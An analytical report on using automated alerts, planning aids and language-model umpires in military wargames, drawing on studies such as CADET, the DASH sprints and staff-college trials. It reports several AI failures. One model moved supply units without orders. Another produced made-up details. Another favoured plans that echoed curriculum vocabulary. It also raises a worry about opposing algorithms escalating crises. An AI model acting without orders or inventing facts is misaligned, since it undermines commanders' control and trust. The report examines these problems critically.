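Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 that an imperfect aid does more harm than good when its reliability, the proportion of its judgements that are correct, is below 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. They then plotted the scores against reliability and found where the fitted line crossed from harm to benefit.

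70% is an uncertain rule for designers. When Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed at 65% and the interval widened to between 39% and 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm from the aid, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the joystick experiment.

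Reliability is even more misleading for rare events, because it counts correct rejections. In the 10,000-event game, the loose setting is 98% reliable and the strict one 99.9%, but software that never raised an alert would be 99.8% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a real tool that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. The tool comfortably passed the 65% mark if they counted every correct rejection, and failed if they counted none. A wargame's designers would learn more from the number of important events missed and the number of false alerts per watch.

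People can also make poor use of a good alarm. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a test in which an aid with a d′ of 3 gave people its judgements and an estimate of how certain each one was. They combined this advice with their own judgement very inefficiently, and much less well than pairs of people combine theirs. But Wickens and Colcombe note that people may also keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

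### Graded alerts

The software can give several kinds of alert instead of one, such as a yellow warning for "possible" and a red alarm for "probable". Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. Every version flagged 68 out of 100 containers, and the students could not check them.

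| System | Alerts and share true | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | 68 red (43%) | 38 |
| Two kinds | 16 red (88%) | 16 |
| | 52 yellow (29%) | 12 |
| Three kinds | 16 red (88%) | 16 |
| | 18 amber (50%) | 12 |
| | 34 yellow (18%) | 1 |

The graded systems led to fewer needless repairs, but the students missed just as many faulty containers because they often ignored yellow warnings. In the system with two kinds of alert, about 15 of the 52 yellow warnings were true, and the students ignored 40 of the 52. With three kinds, they treated yellow almost as if it meant "safe".

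Designers could leave out the weakest alerts if people ignore them anyway. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared graded systems with a single alert set to a strict threshold. The strict alert missed more events by itself, but people working with it missed the fewest overall. This could happen in the invented game, where Blue's watch officer would catch 16 of the 20 important events by answering every alert from the strict setting, but only about three by answering a random 16% of the alerts from the loose one.

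More detailed alerts can also hurt performance when the software is reliable. In Zhou's X-ray screening experiment, 18 students searched images of bags with help from software that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. At 90%, students did worse with graded messages than with a plain "danger" or "safe", and their d′ of 1.87 was well below the software's 2.56. Only six students worked at each reliability level, so this result is a reason to test graded alerts before a game rather than to rule them out.

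In a wargame, a yellow alert makes most sense if it leads to a different action from a red one. A red alert could interrupt the watch officer, while a yellow one goes onto a list that somebody reads every hour. If nobody is assigned to read that list, the yellow alerts will probably go unread.

### Fewer interruptions

Barrick's alert combines three warnings into one, which designers call bundling. Three separate alerts would interrupt the player three times over a single decision. The wording of a bundle needs care because, if each report has an independent 90% chance of being right, there is only a 73% chance that all three weapons are in range but a 99.9% chance that at least one is. A bundle can also hide a later threat. If a fourth battery cuts off the player's retreat, the software should raise a new alert even if the player has dismissed the first three warnings.

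Another way to reduce interruptions is to skip the alert when the player has already seen the problem. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tried this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each played a mission commander protecting a convoy with three simulated drones, while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. After an event such as the enemy shooting down a drone, the software alerted the student only if they did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds. The alert was a message, a colour change or blinking.

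Students scored higher with these cues on a measure combining the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late air strikes reported. But the gain appeared only among those who had done the trial without cues first, so practice probably explains part of it. The cues did not make students reliably faster at their first decision after an interruption. In interviews, 88% said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and may have worked without conscious attention, but the finding also leaves some doubt about whether the cues caused the improvement.

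A ten-day game could use a simpler version, in which the software holds back an alert if the player has just opened that part of the map. Both versions rely on players noticing what they look at. The frigate experiments give reason to doubt this, since some students looked straight at a change and still missed it. For anything that could sink a ship, the software should ask the player to acknowledge the alert.

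### An opponent who learns the trigger

The calculations so far assume that events don't depend on the alarm, which isn't true against a thinking enemy. If Red works out what sets off Blue's alarm, Red can plan around it. An article in War on the Rocks describes how both sides in submarine warfare try to detect each other without revealing themselves.

Suppose Blue's software raises an alert whenever a Red ship crosses a certain line. Red can stop its ships a mile short of the line, wait for a moonless night and cross all at once. The software might have detected 95% of ships that crossed at random, but that rate is a poor guide to how well it detects ships whose captains are trying to avoid it. Blue's watch officer is most vulnerable if the software has performed well so far, because the officer then has reason to assume that no alert means no ship has crossed.

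Red can also set off the alarm on purpose. If a patrol boat crosses the line and turns back ten times a night, it adds 100 needless alerts over ten nights. The share of true alerts then falls from 9% to 6% at the loose setting, and from 62% to 13% at the strict one. A strict threshold does not protect against feints real enough to pass it. If Blue ignored patrol boats, Red could send the attack behind one.

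Whether this spoils the game depends on how Red found out. If Red noticed that Blue's aircraft took off every time a boat crossed the line, that is good play, and analysts should record it as a finding about Blue's plan. If Red's players know the line because they used the same software in last month's game, they are exploiting the software, and the result is weak evidence about a real war. Control staff can change the settings between games and ask Red's players after each game what they knew.

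During play, Blue's best defence is probably to avoid depending on one trigger. The software could combine several signs, such as a ship's course, its radio silence and the absence of fishing boats that are usually there. Blue can also have someone check a few quiet areas of the map each watch, chosen at random so that Red can't predict them.

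## Decision aids that propose plans

After an alert, the player still has to decide what to do. A planning aid usually suggests several courses of action, which are candidate plans for which forces do what, where and when.

Most of the evidence on these aids comes from military trials in which people planned for a few hours at most. The organisations that ran the trials wrote many of the accounts. Other evidence comes from an older experiment with blind judging and a recent test of language models on planning documents. Nobody in these studies used an aid through a game lasting days.

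### From a map to a list of plans

Suppose it is 08:00 on the second day of the invented game. Blue's destroyers are due in the strait at 10:00, a Red submarine is somewhere nearby, and the Blue submarine that should be protecting them is 60 nautical miles to the north. A planning aid would deal with this in five steps:

1. Encode the situation. The software needs each ship's position, speed, fuel and weapons, the routes it can take, and constraints such as "an escort must reach the strait before the destroyers".
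2. Generate options by combining forces, tasks and times.
3. Check feasibility, for instance whether each ship can arrive in time and whether a plan needs the same ship in two places.
4. Rank the plans that pass, using a score that reflects what the commander wants.
5. Explain which facts and preferences the ranking depends on.

With invented speeds and risks, the result might look like this:

| Plan | Feasibility check | Delay | Chance of losing a destroyer |
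|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the submarine, enter at 10:00 | Fails: 60 miles at 15 knots takes 4 hours | | |
| Recall the submarine, enter at 12:00 | Passes | 2 hours | 5% |
| Send the frigate as escort, enter at 10:00 | Passes: 30 miles at 20 knots takes 1.5 hours | None | 12% |
| Enter at 10:00 without an escort | Fails, unless the commander drops the escort rule | None | 30% |

To rank the two plans that pass, the software has to know how bad a loss is compared with a delay. If losing a destroyer is as bad as L hours of delay, then:

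expected cost = hours of delay + chance of loss × L

Waiting for the submarine scores 2 + 0.05L and using the frigate scores 0.12L, where lower is better. The frigate plan ranks first if L is below about 29 hours, and the submarine plan ranks first above that. Only the commander can supply L, so a display that shows the ranking without L omits the most important judgement behind it.

### Optimisers, rules and language models

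An optimiser searches the possible plans for the one with the best score. Its answer depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and nobody knows a figure like that 12% very precisely. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* that in uncertain situations a range of near-optimal plans may help people more than a single "optimal" one. Here, that would mean showing both plans and the value of L at which their ranking reverses.

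A rule-based planner applies steps that experts have written down. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes one called CADET, which the US Army began funding in the 1990s. An officer enters a broad plan, such as an attack along a certain route to destroy an enemy battalion, and CADET turns it into up to 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds.

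CADET expands 10 to 20 tasks at a time. It assigns units to them, finds routes and estimates losses and fuel before expanding more, because a longer route can change what a unit has to do when it arrives. It also adds the enemy's expected reactions to the plan. If a Blue unit has to pass through another unit's lines within range of Red's guns, one rule adds a Red barrage and another adds Blue tasks to find the guns and fire back. CADET stops after this third step because a fourth would be too uncertain to be useful. It doesn't compare all of Red's possible replies, so a clever enemy may do something else and make much of the plan wrong.

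When CADET detects an infeasible step, it still finishes the plan and highlights the problem. Kott and colleagues designed it this way because officers often knew how to work around the problem or were willing to accept the risk. The fourth plan in the table above is listed as infeasible, but the commander can overrule that judgment.

Language models can work from ordinary prose, which avoids much of the encoding. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a system that takes mission details as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. But a language model can write a convincing plan without calculating whether the ships have enough fuel.

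A model can also leave things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model marked the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts, and the best model met 62% of them.

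About 60% of the failures were omissions. The models found 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. They scored 72% on listing constraints but only 38% on identifying decisions the commander would face later. A typical brief also contained about four of the specific mistakes that the experts had listed in advance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested no human staffs, so the study doesn't show whether 62% is better or worse than people would do.

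These strengths and weaknesses suggest using the methods together. A language model could read the orders and draft plans, and a rule-based program could check distances, fuel and timing. The checker would still pass a plan that left a port unprotected if nobody had encoded the port as something to protect.

CADET has been compared with human planners more carefully than the other aids. Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks that Army staffs had planned by hand in past exercises and had CADET plan them too. A retired officer changed 2% to 3% of the entries in CADET's plans. The researchers then produced each plan in both a human and a machine style, adding spelling mistakes to some of CADET's, and gave them to nine judges, mostly serving officers. On a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4. Each judge saw only four plans,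 so the study could have missed a real difference of about a point.

Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, nearly all of it spent on review. People who had seen similar exercises estimated that the staffs needed 16 person-hours per plan, about 40 times as much. The CADET figure leaves out the time needed to enter the broad plan.

### The Air Force sprints

The best-known recent trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams write programs for part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. The battle managers try the programs in simulations and give suggestions to the developers, who sit nearby.

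Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, explains that the first event measured the benefit of the new tools by having battle managers work through one scenario without them and then a similar one with them. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first scenario.

| Event | Task | Software teams | Published results |
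|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the possible actions against a target or other object | 4 companies, 1 Air Force | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 6 companies, 1 Air Force | Answers in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options as human-only teams; errors about as common as people's |
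| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | 6 companies, 1 Air Force | Plans in under a minute, 97% of them viable for the best tool; people took about 19 minutes, with 48% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 Air Force | Five or six jobs in the time one had taken, according to one officer |
| Latest DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | Military and industry teams | No figures for speed or viability |

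Deb Henley, who wrote most of the official accounts, works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that includes the host squadron. Her releases give the main results but not the number of crews or how much their scores varied.

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' programs in DASH 2 each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Seventy percent of one program's recommendations were valid, and officials calculated that a single correction would have raised this above 90%.

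Officials have given different figures for the speed-up. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software took about 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a factor of 120. He also said the software produced 10 options and the operators three, far short of a thirty-fold increase. The smaller speed-up may include the time people took to choose an option, but neither account explains the difference.

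General Claude also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, the software had matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. He thought the developers had too little time to build in checks. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

After DASH 3, Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. The plans could still have been bad, since a plan can fail without containing anything invented, for example by using a real missile that can't see through cloud. Henley also notes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. DASH 3 was therefore a limited test of whether the developers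 had solved the problem General Claude described.

The May 2026 event, MASH, connected three programs from different companies. According to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third added the support they needed. One captain said his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though he had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said the early trends matched those of previous sprints, but the analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* in July.

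A Space Force officer led the crew in the July 2026 event, and software showed developers the results of each run as it happened. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the event focused on game theory and problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to those in a real wargame, but it is harder to measure what percentage of the answers are valid.

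### Who judged the plans

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force itself evaluated the DASH 3 plans. Neither this article nor Henley's names the judges, gives their criteria, or says whether they knew which plans came from a machine. CADET's judges did not know, so its older, less impressive result is easier to trust.

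The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% appears to be typical for people. Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if the tools are equally good. If seven equally good tools had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest would on average be 13.5 points above their true level. That isn't enough to explain the 49-point gap, but the accounts omit the other tools' scores, so the typical tool's lead over people could be much smaller.

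One can reasonably compare the best tool with an ordinary crew, because the Air Force can give every crew a copy of its best program but can't copy its best officers. Before distributing the program, it would need to test it again on new problems.

The scenario was also especially hard for people. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them "outside of their comfort zone", with an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Most of them had trained for air operations. People and machines received the same background material of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so its software could read it, and the 19-minute comparison leaves out that work.

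A staff in a long game might be similarly overloaded on the first morning, but by the fifth day it should know its own ships. The 48% figure therefore probably underestimates how well such a staff would do.

Building courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making a plan that forces can carry out. If each step were 97% reliable, and errors were independent and nobody caught them, only about 67% of plans would get through all 13 steps without an error. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

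### Two trials at the staff college

Officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College have tried writing the plans themselves and using language models to work out what would happen. Military planners call this "wargaming" a course of action, but under the definition used here, it is closer to an exercise than a wargame if software controls the enemy.

Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by two staff members and four students, describes an event on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers spent three days planning a Pacific campaign and then tested their plans. Each turn, they entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet, and the model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions and supplies. The two groups completed a total of nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one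 or two. The article reports a fivefold increase in throughput, but if the groups played separately, each averaged four or five turns, so the gain per group was between two and five times.

On the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed at a base. The officers had to correct the model repeatedly, raising the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvoes and stopping it from moving supply units without orders. Groups using AI identified 40% more risks and branches, according to the article, which doesn't describe any independent check of whether those risks were real.

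Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by an instructor, Thad Weist, and two students, describes the other trial. For their first plan, they gave the model a prompt that detailed every friendly action. The results consistently favoured friendly forces, and the staff had to keep intervening. For the second, they ran two copies of the model side by side, giving one the same kind of detailed prompt and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the second copy's results much more realistic.

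Weist and his students think that too much detail restricted the model's reasoning. Another possibility is that the friendly side looked stronger because the prompt described its actions for pages and included little about the enemy. Testing a prompt with equal detail for both sides would help to separate these explanations, and the comparison would be more convincing if the judges didn't know which prompt produced which result.

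In one turn, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy ones. The model estimated that the friendly force would be left at 75% strength and the enemy at 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked why, the model cited full air and artillery support, and the staff realised that they had assumed both would be weak. They reran the turn, and the estimate of remaining friendly strength fell to 65% with weak artillery, 70% with weak air support and 55% with both weak. The article concludes that the model's logic was sound. The reruns show that its estimates changed in a sensible direction, but they can't show that 75% was correct.

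### Three hundred plans to read

The one-hour experiment produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If a battle manager spent 12 seconds reading each one, they would need an hour to read the options for one problem and 20 hours to read them all. Of every 300 options, 90 would be invalid at a 70% validity rate and nine at 97%.

Blue's commander can't spend that hour. The frigate needs 90 minutes to reach the strait, so it has to leave by 08:30. If the commander reads from 08:00 to 09:00, the frigate plan will no longer be feasible.

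Reading only the top five plans takes a minute, but all five may be wrong. If each had an independent 70% chance of being valid, the chance that all five were bad would be about 0.2%. The actual chance can be higher because mistakes in a list like this often have the same cause. If the software has no data on cloud, every plan that uses an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is wrong, and all five may use one. Ranking can even push such plans to the top, because their scores leave out the effect of cloud.

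A separate feasibility check can reduce the number of plans people have to read. If it caught 80% of the 90 bad plans and rejected no good ones, 18 bad plans would remain among 228, or about 8%. But the check has to use information that the generator lacks, or it will let the same errors through.

Grouping the plans would probably help more. Many of the 300 are likely to be small variations on a few ideas, such as the same escort leaving ten minutes later. Blue's commander could see one example of each idea, with the assumption most likely to make it fail, and ask for variations only after choosing one.

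People may still find the plans hard to read. CADET's users had difficulty with its tables, even though the Army had used the format for years. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table works better for recording one's own thinking than for explaining someone else's. At the staff college, officers checked each result in 60 to 90 seconds. To read even the shortest report in that time, an officer would have to read more than 500 words a minute, about twice the normal speed for careful reading. A group of 16 can divide up the text, but then nobody may notice that two parts contradict each other.

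### Do faster options lead to better decisions?

The argument for these aids has five premises:

1. The aid produces plans faster than a staff does.
2. The staff can use the time it saves.
3. A longer list is more likely to contain a very good plan.
4. The staff can pick that plan out.
5. Acting on it sooner gives a better result.

The trials support the claim about speed well. CADET took about 22 minutes, including review, which is roughly ten times quicker than the three to four hours estimated for a staff. A critic can object that the published times leave out data preparation, but in a long game the staff would prepare much of the data once and use it for days.

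The value of the saved time depends on what was holding the staff up. A plan ready 18 minutes sooner makes little difference if the ships then take six hours to arrive, or if the staff is waiting for the commander to wake up. But battle managers often have a queue of problems, and finishing one sooner lets them start the next. An umpired game also has fixed deadlines for orders, and a staff that drafts its plan early can use the remaining time to look for faults.

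Long lists help only if the plans differ. Three hundred plans from one program can all miss the same thing, as with the cloud, and *MA-Bench* shows how much language models leave out. People overlook options too. One sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. A program that suggests the satellite is helpful even if the rest of its plans are useless.

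The weakest premise behind decision aids that propose plans is that the staff can recognise the best one. In DASH 3, about half of the options people wrote themselves were not viable, so the same people might well miss faults in a machine's plans. The usual reply is that finding a fault is easier than writing a plan. The staff college officers did catch several errors, but nobody counted the ones they missed. Experiments in which researchers deliberately give people wrong advice, covered in a later section, are a better test.

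Acting sooner can also make things worse. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) warns that predictive systems are open to deception, miss rare surprises and can cause runaway crises when opposing algorithms react to each other. White proposes that commanders set limits and automatic cut-offs before the fighting starts. A fast plan doesn't have to mean a fast attack, since Blue can have a plan ready at 08:05 and still wait for better information, but this depends on a commander who is willing to wait. The published DASH results don't show whether faster planning helps or harms the side using it, because they measure speed, number of options and validity, and don't report which side would have won.

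### From an hour of play to ten days

Most of a two-week DASH sprint is spent writing and improving software. The simulation runs lasted about 45 minutes to an hour. These runs are good evidence that a program can quickly suggest plans for a busy crew, but they provide little evidence about whether its advice would still be good on the tenth day of a game.

Problems in a long game are connected. A program that solves 20 problems separately might assign the same tanker to several of them, or spend missiles on Tuesday that Blue will need on Thursday. To avoid this, the ranking has to assign a value to whatever a plan uses up. Nobody can know that value exactly, because it depends on what Red does later.

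Language models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. Officers at the staff college reached this limit in a session of less than three hours and had to restate the situation to the model. A ten-day game would need a separate record of the current situation that the software loads before each new plan. Otherwise, an old order or a sunken ship could reappear in the model's answers.

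Finally, a long game gives the enemy time to learn the patterns in the aid's plans. If Blue's aid sends a frigate ahead of the destroyers every morning, Red needs only a few mornings to work out where to put its submarine. Some planners worried that CADET's plans would be predictable in this way. In a later trial at Fort Leavenworth, one team of eight officers used CADET and other aids while another worked by hand. The aided team finished much faster with plans of similar quality, and the observers saw no sign of formulaic planning. However, the observers were comparing the two teams' plans, and no enemy had several days to learn from them.

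## Automating the work of umpires and analysts

When Blue's commander sends a frigate to a strait, umpires decide what happens to it there. They calculate physical outcomes, such as whether the frigate's sonar picks up a submarine eight miles away. They also judge contested outcomes that have no formula, such as whether a neutral government lets the frigate into port if it is damaged. Analysts go through the record while play continues and find the few decisions that mattered.

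Two of the games below lasted more than a week, so this evidence is closer to long-running wargames than the laboratory sessions on alerts. But most of it comes from people describing their own games or products, often without numbers. The only controlled experiment replayed rulings from a scripted exercise.

### Global 21

Global 21, the nine-day game with over 700 participants, supported the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Compton and colleagues, who include the game's director and its lead analyst, call it the largest and most sophisticated wargame in the Naval War College's history.

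NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says that staff from its Dahlgren laboratory ran computer models live at the college's earlier Global War Games to inform the umpires. At Global 21, simulation became central to adjudication. The game was the first major wargame to use Virtual Wizard, a set of programs that simulate individual ships and the sea and air around them. Umpires used it to work out whether one side could find an enemy ship, fix its position and keep track of it. Virtual Wizard covered only some of the surface ships, and umpires could apply the players' orders during a run in response to events.

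The model needed far more detail than the players normally give. A human umpire can take an order like "Patrol the northern half of the strait" and fill in the rest as a competent subordinate would, but a model needs a course, a speed and a time.

A detailed model needs new decisions partway through a run, which is one reason such models push a game towards running-time play. Suppose a frigate detects an unknown ship at 02:00. Before the model can calculate what happens at 02:10, somebody has to decide whether the frigate closes in, follows at a distance or turns away. Each decision holds up the run, and several models running together would need more of them.

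In Global 21, the Battle Watch made these decisions for each side, working beside the umpires and following the battle minute by minute. Several analysts in the umpires' room helped work out who had made each decision. This matters because if a frigate is lost because a watch officer moved it too close, the loss is weak evidence against the admiral's plan.

Compton and colleagues also warn that the tools can shape the game. If a model takes an hour to run, designers are tempted to build the turns around that hour, and if it accepts only certain kinds of orders, players may give only those.

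The tools also made the game more expensive because they required more computers, secure networks, floor space and specialist staff. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* proposes AI as a way to reduce the cost of analytical wargames, which it puts at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars for a typical game. Global 21 is a counterexample, at least for a large game using detailed models for the first time.

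### Describing a game and analysing it

Analysts at Global 21 tried out the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. They uploaded the game's records during play, and MAGE helped them identify findings related to the game's research questions. They kept these findings separate from those they had produced themselves, then compared the two sets. This was sensible, because an analyst who reads the machine's list first can't tell what they would have noticed without it.

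Compton and colleagues don't say how many findings the two lists shared or how many important ones each missed. After trying MAGE and other language models, they concluded that AI is very good at recounting what happened in a wargame but not yet reliable at working out what it means.

The importance of an event in a wargame depends on context. Losing a ship may matter more if no other ship can do its job, and a decision may look minor until the enemy responds to it several turns later. A model can accurately report that something happened without indicating why it mattered.

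The other reason is that the records are scattered and inconsistent. The account of one decision might be split between a map on a slide, a line in a spreadsheet and an observer's notes. Umpires describing the same fight might refer to the same ship by its hull number, a three-letter code or its name, and a program that takes these for different ships could count one sinking as three. Experienced analysts can sort this out because they know the scenario and the people who wrote the notes, whereas an AI tool has only the files.

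Compton and colleagues therefore want staff to structure the data as they record it. Every unit would have one identifier that everybody uses. Each decision would have a time, and a link from the player's reason to the result. Each observation would also show who recorded it and in what role. In the invented game, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 2, 09:40 |
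| Unit | BLUE-SUPPLY-02 (ammunition ship) |
| Decision | Move to the southern port, 600 nautical miles away |
| Decided by | Blue's logistics officer |
| Reason given | Possible Red submarine near the anchorage |
| Result | Arrived on day 4 at 01:40 |
| Recorded by | Observer in Blue's planning room |

When records include players' reasons for their decisions, an analyst can trace any finding the AI proposes back to the entries behind it. Data-exchange standards can set the format, but someone still has to ask players, such as the logistics officer, for their reasons and type them in. This adds work during a busy game, but the records would help human analysts even if AI never improved.

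The poor results may not apply to other tools. Compton and colleagues limit them to the systems they used, on a secure network, with the files Global 21 produced. A stronger model might match hull numbers to names without help, but it still couldn't recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

### Giving the machine structured rules

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway found that structure also helps with umpiring. On 28 November 2025 it held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, which tested language models as umpires, players' assistants, commanders and scenario writers. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases:

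1. AI played the whole game alone. The story held together well, but the AI made critical errors in following the game's procedures.
2. People and AI played together. The AI was good at explaining the rules and weaker at applying them accurately.
3. They played together again, after the staff had put the rules into a structured format. The AI followed the rules much better and its rulings were clearer.

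A rule written in prose might be "ships low on fuel should slow down." A structured version would set a maximum speed of 10 knots for a ship with less than 20% of its fuel remaining. The structured version leaves less for the model to interpret, and ordinary software can check whether the ruling is consistent with it.

The centre published no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some of the gain may also have come from practice, because the structured rules came last, after the staff had already worked with the AI once. Running the two cooperative phases in the opposite order with a second group would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of practice.

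The US Army's staff college reached a similar design for the AI umpire described earlier. According to Small Wars Journal, the staff gave the model probability tables for missile attacks, a lettered and numbered grid because it handled geography poorly, and a strictly formatted spreadsheet for orders. Officers still had to correct the model repeatedly, so structure reduces the umpires' work but doesn't eliminate it.

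NATO has been cautious about going further. Magnuson (2026) reported in June that the alliance had used AI to help organise a major exercise for the first time, on a small scale, and that its leaders were asking for more.

### A language model in the umpires' room

The US Army War College, by contrast, has used AI in a game with few fixed rules. Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield described the game, Pacific Strategy, in September 2025 in War Room, the college's online journal. Student teams spend three days fighting over Taiwan. The first day covers a six-month crisis, the second covers two months of war in two turns, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting in two more turns.

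Each turn, a team briefs the faculty for 30 minutes and hands in a map and a written plan, usually of five to ten pages. The faculty then work through these steps:

1. They discuss the main results among themselves.
2. They upload both teams' plans to a language model that already has the scenario and course material.
3. They ask it where the plans collide and what outcome it recommends.
4. They have it write a timeline of events and an intelligence report for each team.
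5. They review the report, correct any errors and give it to the students, 30 to 60 minutes after a short spoken briefing.

If the plans led to a large battle, the faculty decided who won and the model estimated the losses. In one turn, it generated a report of a failed southern landing, with about 70% of two amphibious brigades lost. This split seems reasonable because it left the contested judgement to the faculty. But a figure like 70% can look like a calculation when it is only a plausible guess that fits the faculty's decision. If students use it to plan the next turn, it affects the game as much as a calculated loss would.

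The third step gave the model more influence. On the first trial, the faculty did not tell it how to decide which plan was better. It compared how the plans balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined land, sea, air and other forces, and how they used allies. The faculty noticed that these criteria broadly matched the curriculum, which they had loaded and told the model to prioritize. A plan that used the course's vocabulary might therefore have scored well even if it would have failed against a real enemy. The faculty suggest writing down the criteria beforehand, which would at least let students and instructors argue about them.

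The model's reports occasionally included made-up information, which the faculty had to edit out during review. The faculty also changed outcomes deliberately, for instance to make students deal with a disabled ship. The government's AI service kept freezing and losing information, so the teams moved to commercial systems, often on instructors' personal subscriptions. Using commercial systems this way would be unacceptable in a game that used secret plans.

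Many of the questions were factual and required no judgement. Students and instructors kept asking how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours (at most 2,160 nautical miles at 30 knots) or how much ammunition there is on Guam. A shared sheet of such figures would be a more reliable source for these answers than a language model, and the faculty recommend one.

War Room reports that the results were "universally positive". No seminar played the same turns without AI, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the language model and how much from dropping the complicated rules of the college's earlier games.

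### GenWar and the case for speed

A language model that estimates battle losses has to both interpret the orders and decide their results. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) separates these tasks in a system called GenWar. Players give orders in ordinary English, the language model turns them into detailed instructions, and a conventional simulation calculates the results. NextGen Defense calls GenWar a "translator" for such simulations.

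AFSIM is a simulation that the US military uses to model weapons and battles. Normally an analyst plans how each ship or aircraft will behave, codes the plan into AFSIM and studies the output. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a test in which a language model took over that work. The scenario had two friendly players and one enemy, and a person or a language model could play any of them. The laboratory expected such tools could cut the time needed to plan and run a game from months to as little as a few days, and it had already set up one new scenario in under two weeks.

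AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* reports that GenWar returns results in about a minute, compared with months for traditional methods. This comparison overstates GenWar's advantage, because the two methods produce different kinds of results. Kelly Diaz, a programme manager at APL, says simulation studies lasting three to twelve months go into a much different level of detail, and APL does not expect GenWar to replace them. GenWar is meant to give people a better basis for discussion than opinion.

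Errors are easier to find when a language model codes the orders and AFSIM calculates the results separately. If Blue says "hold the strait" and the language model codes this as "stay within five miles of the strait", AFSIM will correctly calculate the results of an order that Blue never gave. Umpires could catch this mistake by having Blue read the coded order before the run. A system that turned Blue's sentence directly into a list of sunken ships would produce no coded order to check.

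Speed also makes repetition possible. Kevin Mather, who leads the work, says the tool's real power is that a user who doubts a result can rewind the clock and try something else. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that goes further, *Snow Globe*, in which AI can run every stage of a text-based wargame, so researchers can play it many times and see a range of outcomes.

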